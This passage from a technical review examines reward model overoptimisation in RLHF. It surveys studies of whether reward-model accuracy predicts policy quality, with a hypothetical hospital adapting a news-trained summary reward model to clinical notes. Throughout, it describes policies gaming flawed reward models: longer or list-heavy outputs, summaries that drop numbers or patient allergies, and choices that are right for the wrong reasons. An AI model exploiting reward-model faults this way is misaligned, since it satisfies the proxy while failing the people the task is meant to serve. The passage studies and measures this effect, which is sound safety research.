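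A KL penalty made training stop earlier on the same curve but didn't measurably improve the true reward at any given KL divergence. The researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. They also repeated the experiment with a policy of 6 billion parameters, which had less to gain, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's. If that is true in general, a team could save compute by using a small policy to look for the peak, but the evidence covers only two sizes.

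One result favours held-out evaluation. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out labels would hold up equally well under optimisation, regardless of their size and amount of training data. They found what they call weak evidence for this at n = 1,000. However, the held-out labels came from the same stand-in and the same starting policy as the training labels, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether this holds under new conditions.

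### When the better-adapted model loses

The best-of-n formula shows how the two grades can disagree when a team adapts a reward model. Suppose the adapted model has α = 1.0 and β = 0.25, and the unadapted one has α = 0.8 and β = 0.1. The gains below are in standard deviations of the doctors' ratings.

| n | KL divergence | Gain, adapted model | Gain, unadapted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
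| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 4,096 | 7.32 | 0.88 | 1.43 |

Under best-of-n sampling, the adapted model leads the unadapted one at n = 4, ties with it near n = 16 and trails it at larger n. The adapted model's gain peaks at a KL divergence of 4, or n of about 150. The unadapted model's gain would peak at a KL divergence of 16, which best-of-n reaches only at about 24 million draws.

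Held-out accuracy would favour the adapted model. If the errors at light pressure behave like independent noise and the scores are normally distributed, α is about √2 times the correlation ρ between the scores and the true reward (exactly √2 times for a policy that follows the tilting formula). By the formula derived earlier, the two values of α then correspond to accuracies of 75% and 69%. The adapted model is better at light pressure, and the doctors' 200 pairs would probably show this, as would a policy test at n = 4.

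This case is invented, but the pattern is plausible. Fine-tuning on a few labels on the starting policy's outputs could improve a reward model's scoring of ordinary clinical summaries while teaching it shortcuts that fail on unusual ones. Adaptation could equally well lower β, in which case the adapted model's advantage over the unadapted one would grow with pressure. Only a test at several levels of pressure can distinguish these two possibilities.

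Dividing the formula by d gives R/d = α − β × d, a straight line, so without noise, measurements at two values of n would be enough to find α and β. If each measured gain has an error of 0.05 standard deviations, measuring the adapted model at n = 4 and n = 256 gives a β of 0.25 with an error of about 0.05. This is precise enough to distinguish it from the unadapted model's 0.1, but not to forecast the gain at a much larger n.

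### Equal accuracy, different favourites

Eisenstein and colleagues studied reward models with nearly the same held-out accuracy. They trained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each model saw. They fine-tuned each model five separate times on human preferences, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

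Two of these near-identical models from different pretraining runs picked different best-of-16 outputs more than half the time, both for Reddit summaries and for chat assistant replies. Each reward model also scored its own picks much higher than the others did, and the gap was larger between models with different pretraining. PPO training further reduced the reward models' agreement on how to rank the policy's outputs, particularly when the KL penalty was weak.

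Two reward models can pick different summaries of equal quality, so disagreement about favourites does not prove that some of the 25 models produce much better policies than others. But some policies did differ visibly when Eisenstein and colleagues trained chat assistants on five reward models with different pretraining seeds. With three of them, the share of answers written as lists rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% in the human-labelled data. A team that compares one adapted reward model with one unadapted model could therefore mistake a difference caused by the seed for an effect of adaptation, so the protocol retrains the reward models too.

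Eisenstein and colleagues conclude from the same experiments that a judge can overestimate a policy's performance when it was trained on the same preference data as the reward models under test. They used two judges. One was a larger T5 reward model trained on that data. The other was PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen the data and was prompted to choose the better of two replies. After PPO training, PaLM 2's judgements showed more overoptimisation than the T5 judge's. They also think that splitting the preference data, with one reward model for training and another for judging, may not be enough when both models have the same pretraining.

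The hospital could use a larger reward model as the judge, trained on the editors' 20,000 news pairs and the doctors' 200, but it would probably share any bias toward brevity with the reward model it was judging. A general language model avoids that problem, but its judgments may not match doctors' preferences. Even doctors can misjudge a fluent summary if they don't check it against the note. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiments leave out this kind of mismatch between labels and real intent.

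### Ensembles remove the errors that reward models don't share

If reward models with the same accuracy make different errors, combining several of them should cancel some of those errors. Coste and colleagues tried this in a set-up like Gao and colleagues', with a 7-billion-parameter model standing in for the true reward and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest of the five, and the average minus λ times the variance between the five. For the third, λ = 0.5 worked best with best-of-n.

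Suppose four of the models give a bad summary 3 and the faulty fifth gives it 8, while all five give a good summary 3.5. Averaging the scores ranks the bad summary higher, by 4 to 3.5. Taking the lowest score ranks the good one higher, by 3.5 to 3, and so does the variance penalty, by 3.5 to 2.

Coste and colleagues also flipped 25% of the training labels, because human labellers often disagree about that much. Under best-of-n with reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final true reward over the average single model by about 30% without flipped labels and about 75% with them. The two cautious methods showed no overoptimisation, but the simple average did when labels were flipped. Under PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without a notable loss. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong to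 do the same, which noticeably reduced the final true reward.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall of the true reward under PPO, using a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and a 6.7-billion-parameter model as a stand-in for the true reward. It also found that one reward model with three output layers did about as well as three separate models, which greatly reduces the compute an ensemble needs. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other ways to save compute, such as averaging the weights of reward models trained under different conditions.

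Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic, partly because they used human preferences instead of labels from a stand-in. In best-of-n on Reddit summaries, scored by the T5 judge, summaries chosen with a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed reached 87.3%, and one whose members also differed in pretraining reached 90%. Under PPO, the true reward as measured by the T5 judge still fell in some runs, though least often with the more diverse ensembles.

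Some faults survived in every ensemble because all its members shared them. Policies trained on ensembles wrote Reddit summaries about twice as long as before and copied more from the original posts. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries got shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid errors. In the human-labelled data, the preferred summaries were slightly longer and slightly more extractive, and training greatly amplified these small differences.

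Ensembles have a serious limitation in domain adaptation because their members can share errors. Combining five reward models adapted from the same news labels can cancel the random part of their errors. But if all five learned from the editors that short summaries are good, each will give a high score to a summary that omits the patient's allergies, so even the lowest of the five scores will be high.

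### Stopping before the true reward falls

A team could also try to stop training at the right moment. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when to stop if one knows only how far the reward model could be from the true reward. They first measured how often the true reward fell after an initial rise in small simulated tasks, such as grid worlds and random environments, using pairs of random rewards and mixtures of the two. This happened in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That figure doesn't predict the rate for real reward models, because their errors aren't random.

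Their explanation is geometric, as the three-reply example shows. The true scores of the replies are 0, 1 and 2, and model B gives them 0, 2 and 1. Each policy is a point in a triangle, and each corner is a policy that always writes the same reply. The policy starts in the middle, with each reply equally likely, and training always moves it in the direction that raises model B's average score fastest. Probability shifts from reply 1 to reply 2 until reply 1 has none left, and the true average rises from 1 to 1.33. The policy has then reached an edge of the triangle, where the only way to raise model B's score further is to shift probability from reply 3 to reply 2. This lowers the true average, which is back to 1 when reply 2 has all the probability.

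The stopping rule divides the rise in the reward model's score per unit of distance the policy moves by the fastest such rise possible. The team stops training when this ratio falls below sin θ, where θ is the largest angle it believes possible between the reward model and the true reward, after removing differences that don't affect how the rewards rank policies. In the example, the correlation of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees and a threshold of 0.87. At the edge of the triangle the ratio drops from 1 to 0.5, so training stops there and keeps the 1.33.

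The rule is cautious because it protects against every true reward within the angle. Model C, which scores the replies 1, 0 and 2, also has an angle of 60 degrees. Its path also reaches an edge at a true average of 1.33, where the ratio drops to 0.5 and the rule stops training. If training had continued, the true average would have reached 2.

In the simulated tasks, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the reward model was close to the true reward. So a company that can show its adapted model is closer to the doctors' judgement could safely train for longer.

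To use the rule, the company would have to know θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgement, but a sample of ratings that misses a rare fault will make θ look too small, and the rule may then allow as much damage as training without the rule. The team would also have to track how often the policy takes each action in each situation, which Karwowski and colleagues say may be resource-intensive and noisy to estimate in large environments.

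### How much pressure the labels can support

Newer work extends these curves to other training methods and to the number of labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. These methods also overoptimise, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted their curves with about half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. The paper measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to human ones, so the judge was again a stand-in.

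Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the right amount of pressure depends on the number of labels, which Gao and colleagues couldn't reduce to a formula. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible replies are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a fraction p of all replies relevant, and M is the number of labelled comparisons. For any policy with a KL divergence of at most K from a starting policy that ignores the rewards,

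gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The KL divergence limits the gain because a policy that moves only a little can't become much better. The labels also limit it because a policy can choose well only among replies that appear in the data. When K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), more pressure can't raise the limit. If pM is 100, the labels allow a gain of at most 3.3 standard deviations, and a hundred times as many labels raise this only to 4.5.

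Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for the true reward, and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the highest true reward that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192. Among the smallest reward models, the square root of log M, where M is the number of labels, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. But log M explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. The experiment is good evidence that the peak grows very slowly with the number of labels, but weak evidence for the exact formula. They leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

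For the hospital, the useful quantity is p, which measures how much a label on one note helps with another. If all 200 of the doctors' comparisons bore on every note, pM would be 200, and pressure beyond a KL divergence of 6, roughly best-of-1,000, would be wasted. If each comparison bore on only one note in 200, pM would be 1 and the limit would be 1.1, or about best-of-7. Nobody knows the company's p, and the theory assumes that reward models don't generalise from one reply to another, though real ones do. The experiments avoided this problem by using the stand-in to find each peak, but the company would need the doctors to rate summaries at several levels of pressure.

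## Does accuracy predict policy outcomes across many reward models?

The worked examples show that held-out accuracy can mislead a team, but not how often. To find out, researchers measure the accuracy of a set of reward models, optimise a policy against each, and check whether the more accurate models gave better policies. They usually report a correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when accuracy and policy outcome are unrelated. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and Spearman's compares only how the models rank on each measure.

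Published correlations between accuracy and policy outcomes range from 0.87 to below zero. Accuracy predicts outcomes fairly well for best-of-n sampling, and for reward models that differ only in how noisy their training labels were. It predicts them poorly when a team chooses among several decent reward models of different origins and then uses reinforcement learning.

### Ten reward models that differ only in label noise

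Wen and colleagues trained the ten label-flipped reward models mentioned earlier on the same roughly 105,000 comparisons. Each model served in turn as the stand-in true reward, with the other nine as candidates, which gave 90 pairs from only ten optimised policies per method. For example, the policy trained on model 3 is the ideal policy when model 3 is the stand-in, and a candidate's policy when another model is.

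The reward models and the starting policy came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Wen and colleagues optimised the policy with either best-of-1,280 sampling or PPO without a KL penalty, using 2,733 prompts from RewardBench, a public collection of prompts with better and worse replies. Accuracy was the share of RewardBench pairs that a candidate ranked the same way as the stand-in did. The policy outcome was the normalised drop ratio, the share of the possible gain in true reward that the candidate delivered.

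The Spearman correlation between accuracy and policy performance was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Kendall's coefficient, which is based on how many pairs of results are in the same order, was 0.66 and 0.47. So for two results picked at random, the one with the higher accuracy also had the better policy about 83% of the time with best-of-n and 73% of the time with PPO, compared with 50% by chance.

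A team usually wants the best reward model, not a full ranking. For each stand-in, Wen and colleagues took the most accurate candidate, found its policy's rank among the nine, and averaged one divided by that rank. The average would be 1 if the most accurate candidate always gave the best policy, and about 0.31 if candidates were chosen at random. It was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO.

The PPO figures are rough. Wen and colleagues varied the KL penalty with the same ten reward models, and the run with no penalty gave a Spearman correlation of 0.48, although nominally the same settings had given 0.61 before. A penalty of 0.05 raised the correlation to 0.67. They think a modest penalty makes PPO more predictable by keeping the policy closer to its starting point. But the penalty also made the most accurate reward model a worse choice, lowering its average reciprocal rank from 0.52 with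 no penalty to 0.40 at 0.05 and 0.38 at 0.1, not far above chance.

The design also favours accuracy, because random label flips are about as close as an experiment can get to independent noise, the one kind of error for which accuracy would determine the outcome. Wen and colleagues tried two other ways of producing different reward models, both with best-of-n. In one, they used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the other, they trained on the first tenth of the data, the first two tenths and so on. The correlation was much lower in the second case, which they suggest is because those models' accuracies were too similar to tell them apart.

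### When the test prompts are not the policy's prompts

The company's situation also differs in that most of its labels are on news, but it will use the policy on clinical notes. Wen and colleagues ran two tests relevant to this difference.

First, they split RewardBench into five categories and correlated accuracy in each category with the policy outcome in every category. Under best-of-n, the outcome on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on maths prompts, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on the other four categories. Accuracy on code was also the best predictor of the outcome on code, with a correlation of 0.72. The pattern was weaker for ordinary chat, where accuracy on safety prompts (0.66) predicted the outcome better than accuracy on chat (0.53).

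Under PPO, accuracy on maths prompts no longer predicted the maths outcome well. The correlation was 0.15, lower than for accuracy on any other category. Wen and colleagues suggest that prompts of different kinds influence one another during PPO, since a single policy learns from all of them. If so, a hospital that trains one policy on discharge notes, radiology reports and referral letters can't rely on the reward model's accuracy on each type of document to predict how well the policy will handle that type.

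In the second test, GPT-4o either reworded a growing share of the test prompts or replaced them with new prompts of the same kind. As the share of reworded prompts rose, the correlation changed little under best-of-n but fell steadily under PPO. Rewording is a small change compared with a move from news to medicine, so a real change of domain would probably weaken the correlation more, although this experiment did not include one.

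### Which comparisons are worth labelling

If the doctors can make only 200 comparisons, the choice of summaries matters. Using summaries written by the company's own starting policy may not make the test more predictive, since Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on the starting policy's replies. With those replies, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and policy outcomes was 0.64 for best-of-n and 0.65 for PPO, compared with 0.75 and 0.61 for RewardBench's original replies, which came from many models.

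The quality of the replies mattered more. Wen and colleagues ranked many replies to each prompt by the stand-in's score and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. The most informative pairs matched a middling reply with a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good reply with a middling one for PPO. The PPO result fits the earlier point that training soon eliminates poor replies. It also creates a difficulty for the company, whose starting policy may write few very good clinical summaries for the doctors to compare.

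Comparing all ten pairs among five replies per prompt raised accuracy's correlation with policy outcomes slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. The best of the other measures tested, a rank correlation called ξ, reached 0.68 and 0.69. These gains are about the size of the variation between test sets. A common calibration measure, which compares a reward model's confidence with how often it is right, was a very weak predictor, at 0.17 and 0.06.

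A fixed labelling budget reduces the benefit further. Seven comparisons are enough to sort five summaries, so 200 comparisons would cover 28 notes and yield 280 ranked pairs. Comparing two summaries per note would cover 200 notes and yield 200 pairs. Wen and colleagues simulated noisy labellers with a fixed budget of comparisons. Collecting more replies per prompt improved best-of-n results, though the gains diminished quickly when the budget was small. It gave no significant advantage for PPO.

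### A benchmark that predicts best-of-n better than PPO

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) covers a much more varied set of reward models. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, maths, safety and following precise instructions. For most prompts, the reward model has to give the highest score to the one good reply out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, which lowers the risk that a reward model has already trained on them.

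Benchmark scores predicted best-of-n results very well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 replies to each prompt from seven standard tests, such as school maths problems and coding exercises. The Pearson correlation between a model's benchmark score and the average test result of the replies it chose was 0.87.

The replies came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model early in its training. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger models, but too many of their 16 replies were correct, so it mattered little which one the reward model chose. The 0.87 therefore applies to a policy with plenty of room to improve.

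They then ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting each run from the same policy, which averaged 54.1 over nine tests. The 17 reward models fall into four groups.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family as the policy, trained on the policy's prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but deliberately spoiled with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
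| Built on a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Same family as the policy, trained only on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.6, improved the policy by only 0.4 points, while one of the spoiled models, which scored 41.4, improved it by 2.3. The gap persisted when Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty. They conclude that for PPO, a reward model should come from the same line of models as the policy.

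The evidence for that rule comes from three reward models that share one base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It is closely related to the policy, Tulu 3 8B, since both descend from Llama 3.1 8B. The same three reward models were the best of the 17 at picking among the starting policy's replies, so the problem arose somewhere during training. One possible reason is that reward models tend to score text higher when it was written by the model they were built on, which Malik and colleagues measured in a separate experiment with 977 prompts. They did not test whether this tendency caused the poor PPO results.

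The two reward models trained only on other prompts are the nearest thing in the experiment to a change of domain. They learned from the Skywork preference data, a mixture of existing datasets with about 80,000 comparisons. Six of the nine models in the first group learned only from the Tulu data, about 270,000 comparisons on the prompts that the policy also trained on. The benchmark ranks both Skywork models above all six Tulu models, whose scores run from 49.8 to 60.0. PPO ranks them the other way, with every Tulu model at 59.5 or higher and neither Skywork model above 58.5. A team that chose by benchmark score would have taken the reward model that was less suited to its own prompts. (The two datasets also differ in size and in who made the judgements, so the prompts may not be the whole reason.)

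Malik and colleagues advise teams to retrain a high-scoring reward model on their own base model and prompts, using the same recipe, instead of using the published model as it is. For the hospital, this would mean building the reward model on the summariser's base model and giving it clinical notes as early as possible.

### How the choice of models changes the coefficient

The Pearson correlation between benchmark score and PPO result, calculated from the published scores, is 0.72 over all 17 reward models. Without the three spoiled models it is −0.72. Over the nine models in the first group it is −0.26, and adding the three spoiled models raises it to 0.88.

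Most of this variation comes from range restriction, which lowers a correlation when the things under study are nearly alike on the measure that is supposed to predict the result. School grades might predict university results well across the whole population and poorly among students whom a university has already selected for their grades. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the restricted correlation is

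r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where r is the correlation over the full range and u is the restricted group's standard deviation on the predictor, divided by the full group's. The 12 models in the first two groups have a standard deviation of 19.2 benchmark points, and the best nine have 5.9, so u is 0.31. The formula turns a correlation of 0.88 into 0.50.

The actual figure, −0.26, is lower still. With nine models, the difference is just small enough to be due to chance. But PPO also seems to have reached a ceiling, because every decent reward model of the right kind took the policy to about 60, and Malik and colleagues got 60.3 by training directly on the preference pairs with no reward model. The nine models did differ in quality, since their best-of-16 results have a correlation of 0.71 with the benchmark.

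The way Malik and colleagues scored PPO may also hide differences between reward models. They report the best intermediate checkpoint for each reward model, over a variety of settings, so a reward model that would have ruined the policy with a little more training looks as good as one that would not. The hospital could pick the best checkpoint this way only if doctors rated summaries from many checkpoints.

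The narrow-range figure is the relevant one for the company, because its four adapted models will probably all be decent, with accuracies a few points apart. A correlation that rests on a few terrible reward models, such as ones trained on flipped labels, shows that accuracy can weed out terrible models. That is useful, but the company probably won't have any that bad among its four.

Other benchmarks have the same problem. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick et al., 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, which combine people's votes between chatbot replies with correct and incorrect answers to five existing tests. Malik and colleagues scored their 17 reward models on it, and across the 14 unspoiled ones, scores on the human-vote part have a correlation of −0.29 with the PPO results. Frick and colleagues had checked their benchmark against policies trained with direct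 preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed set of response pairs. The reward model doesn't score new text from the policy during this training, so the policy has less chance to find the reward model's faults.

### An accuracy that forgives harmless mistakes

If some wrong rankings do no damage, a measure that does not count them as errors should predict the policy outcome better. Harm-aware accuracy follows this reasoning. Shang and colleagues derived it from their theory that training makes an output less likely whenever it scores below the policy's average. The measure counts a comparison as correct if the preferred output scores highest or if every dispreferred output scores below the current policy's average score for that prompt.

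Suppose the reward model gives the policy's summaries of a note an average score of 3. The doctors prefer summary A to summary B, but the reward model gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 2. This is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, because training will push down both summaries. If B had scored 4, it would be an error under both measures, because training would then favour B. To find the average, the company has to sample some summaries from its policy and score them, which takes far less compute than a training run. Harm-aware accuracy can also miss harmful errors, such as a score of 1 for A when A is the best summary the policy can write.

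Shang and colleagues tested the measure with 13 reward models, chosen to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores, and four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They trained each language model on each reward model three times, for 156 runs in total, using RLOO, a policy-gradient method that needs less compute than PPO. They used ArmoRM, a reward model not among the 13, as the true reward.

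Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher Spearman correlation with the gain in true reward than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy lost less of the possible gain than choosing by ordinary accuracy. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 for every version of accuracy and was negative in some settings. Shang and colleagues also tried weighting each comparison by how likely the policy was to write its outputs, but this didn't help consistently.

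Accuracy predicted policy outcomes less well here than in Wen and colleagues' study, which found 0.61. Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on the same prompts that the policy trained on, with the same stand-in that judged the policy, so a change of conditions can't be the reason. More likely, the 13 reward models differ in more ways than Wen and colleagues' ten, which shared a base model and training data. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work by their co-author Noam Razin, which found that a reward model that gives similar scores to all of a policy's outputs trains it slowly, even if it ranks them correctly. Accuracy measures only the ranking. And since the same 13 reward models trained policies from three families, many must have been paired with a policy of a different lineage, which Malik and colleagues warn about.

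The researchers who proposed harm-aware accuracy also tested it. They report similar trends with a second set of prompts, a different stand-in and a GPT model as the judge. The improvement over ordinary accuracy therefore seems real, but too small for harm-aware accuracy to replace a policy test.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models are language models that write out an assessment of two replies before naming the better one. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, used this to examine why a reward model makes its choices. They began with two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks:

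- 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3
- 87.9% and 88.5% on a version of RewardBench 2 that uses pairs
- 65.2% and 65.1% on the human-vote part of Preference Proxy Evaluations

Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B each served as the reward model for training a copy of Qwen3-8B under the same set-up. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of maths, coding and general ability, while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse.

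Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the reward models' written assessments. Gemini-3-Pro, a large general model, produced a reference explanation for each correct choice and judged whether the reward model's explanation matched it. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had an explanation that did not match, against 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Lai and colleagues call this mismatch spurious correctness. In the hospital example, the reward model might prefer the right summary because it is shorter, while the doctors prefer it because it lists the patient's allergies. The choice counts toward accuracy, but a policy trained on the reward model would learn to write short summaries.

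The F-Score, a proposed replacement for accuracy, is the share of comparisons in which the reward model gets both the choice and the explanation right. On HelpSteer3, it is 30.6% for RRM-32B and 44.5% for Qwen3-14B. Across the tested reward models, the F-Score had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the average performance of the resulting policies, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy.

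The gap between accuracy and the F-Score as predictors depends heavily on one model, RRM-32B. The other six reward models with published scores are all versions of Qwen3 with 8 or 14 billion parameters. Over those six, accuracy has a correlation of 0.81 with policy performance on HelpSteer3, 0.66 on RewardBench 2 and 0.65 on the human votes, while the F-Score has correlations of 0.90, 0.81 and 0.92. The published coefficients are consistent with a calculation over all seven models if RRM-32B's policy averaged about 54.8, close to the untrained policy's 53.9. So accuracy was a reasonable guide among the Qwen3 models but did not predict the poor result from RRM-32B, the only reward model from another team.

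Two features of the test favour the F-Score. First, Lai and colleagues trained two of the seven reward models to give explanations that match a reference, which is nearly what the F-Score measures, and those two produced the best policies. The F-Score may therefore partly indicate which models were trained this way. Second, Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches, so the score depends on one model's standard for a good explanation, although Lai and colleagues checked its judgments against human annotators.

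The company could still try the idea with little effort. Doctors who compare two summaries could note in a few words why they chose one, and the company could check whether the reward model's explanation matches. This requires a reward model that writes explanations. If the model outputs only a number, the company would have to infer what affects the score by changing one thing at a time, for example by deleting the allergies from a good summary and seeing whether the score falls.

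### Why the coefficients differ

| Study | Reward models | Change between accuracy test and policy's use | Optimiser | Judge of the policy | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, differing in label noise | None in the main test | Best-of-1,280 | Another of the ten models | Spearman 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | The same 10 | None in the main test | PPO | Another of the ten models | Spearman 0.61 |
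| Malik and colleagues | 113 of many kinds | Different prompts | Best-of-16 | Seven standard tests | Pearson 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17, mixed lineage and training prompts | Different prompts | PPO, best checkpoint | Nine standard tests | Pearson 0.72, or −0.72 without the three spoiled models |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 of many kinds | None in the main test | RLOO | ArmoRM | Spearman below 0.4, sometimes negative |
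| Lai and colleagues | 7 that write explanations | Different prompts | Reinforcement learning | Eight standard tests | Pearson 0.22 to 0.38 |

The optimiser accounts for much of the variation in how well accuracy predicts policy outcomes. Best-of-n only chooses among replies that the starting policy would write, and a test set can cover such replies well. Reinforcement learning moves the policy further, to text that the test set may not contain. In both studies that tried the two methods on the same reward models, accuracy predicted the results of best-of-n better than those of reinforcement learning.

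How well accuracy predicts policy outcomes also depends on why the reward models differ. Label noise affects accuracy and policy outcomes in much the same way, so the two move together. A different base model can raise accuracy while making the reward model worse for training a particular policy, as the three Llama Instruct models did. A company that adapts one news model by four methods is somewhere between these cases. Its candidates share a base model and 20,000 labels, which should help accuracy rank them, but the adaptation methods could change the kinds of faults the models have as well as the number.

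Correlations estimated from only a few reward models are imprecise. With seven models and a correlation of 0.37, the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.9. The correlation of 0.87 from 113 models is much more precise, but it describes a very wide range of models under light optimisation pressure.

Changing the prompts between the accuracy test and the policy's use doesn't by itself explain the low coefficients, since Malik and colleagues got their best result with different prompts and Shang and colleagues got a poor one with identical prompts. Only Wen and colleagues varied the prompts while holding the reward models fixed. In their tests, rewording the prompts weakened the link between accuracy and outcome under PPO, and switching to another category weakened it under best-of-n, mainly for maths and code.

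None of these four groups took a reward model trained in one domain, adapted it with data from another, and compared the gain in accuracy with the improvement in the policy. The closest case is the reversal between the Skywork and Tulu reward models, which involved eight models, one starting policy and only general chatbot questions as prompts. Sets of chatbot questions differ from each other far less than clinical notes differ from news articles.

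## Adapted reward models for language models: accuracy gains and policy gains side by side

Several groups have used reward models for language models under new conditions, some with adaptation and some without. They changed the language, writing style, topic or dataset, or studied the change in outputs that training itself causes. Accuracy on target labels usually rises by a few points, and in separate experiments policies usually improve too. Researchers have rarely measured both on the same shift, so there is little direct evidence of how much a point of accuracy improves a policy.

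### Accuracy gains on target labels

Wu and Choudhury tested their domain-invariant training, which uses source labels and unlabelled target text, on four domain shifts. They started from Gemma-2b, a small open model. For comparison, they trained one reward model on source labels alone and another on target labels.

| Training labels | Test data | Source labels only | Domain-invariant training | Target labels |
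|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on Reddit answers in English | The same forums, translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | about 66% |
| Reddit answers rewritten in formal English | The original posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | about 73% |
| Ten pairs from a safety dataset | Other pairs from that dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| Scores for fragments of student essays | Whole essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

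The figures in the last row are rank correlations with human scores, and the others are accuracies.

Domain-invariant training closed the whole gap to target labels on the translated forums, about half of it on the formal posts and the safety pairs, and about a seventh of it on the essays. This pattern fits Wu and Choudhury's theory, which assumes that one true reward covers both conditions. That assumption holds for the translations because each Korean pair keeps the vote that Reddit users gave the English one. It may not hold for the essays, since a good thesis statement and a good essay may call for different judgements. On the essays, two simpler methods did about as well as domain-invariant training. The move from news to clinical notes is probably more like the essays than the translations, since doctors and editors want different things.

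If the reward model's errors behaved like independent noise, the formula derived earlier predicts that raising accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% would let a policy keep 48% of the possible gain instead of 37%. But Wu and Choudhury trained no policy on any of these four shifts, so the prediction is untested.

They also describe how the method can fail badly. Suppose the source task is to pick out the vegetable in a list of fruit, and the target task is to pick out the fruit in a list of vegetables. A reward model could learn "not fruit" from the source and represent the two kinds of list alike. The source and target representations would then match perfectly, but the model would still choose wrongly on the target task.

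### A worked case of grading by accuracy

Le and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments are almost entirely about accuracy. A small teacher model learns from real preference labels in one dataset and then labels more pairs from it. A student with 8 billion parameters learns only from the teacher's labels. Le and colleagues test both models on the source dataset and on two other datasets of the same broad kind. They use three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and summarise the results with three scores:

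- Weak-to-strong raw gain is the student's accuracy on the source minus the teacher's.
- Absolute out-of-distribution gain is the student's accuracy on the target minus the teacher's.
- The net transfer score is the out-of-distribution gain minus any accuracy that the student loses on the source, compared with the teacher.

The next table applies them to students built on Qwen3-8B, with HelpSteer3 as the source and Anthropic Helpful as the target. SEAM is an earlier method in which the large model writes reasons for and against each reply and the small model makes the final choice. ANCHOR is Le and colleagues' method.

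| Reward model | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Raw gain | Out-of-distribution gain | Net transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 75.7% | 59.4% | | | |
| Student, plain training | 72.7% | 59.4% | −3.1 | 0.0 | −3.1 |
| Student, SEAM | 64.2% | 67.6% | −11.6 | +8.2 | −3.4 |
| Student, ANCHOR | 76.1% | 56.8% | +0.3 | −2.6 | −2.6 |

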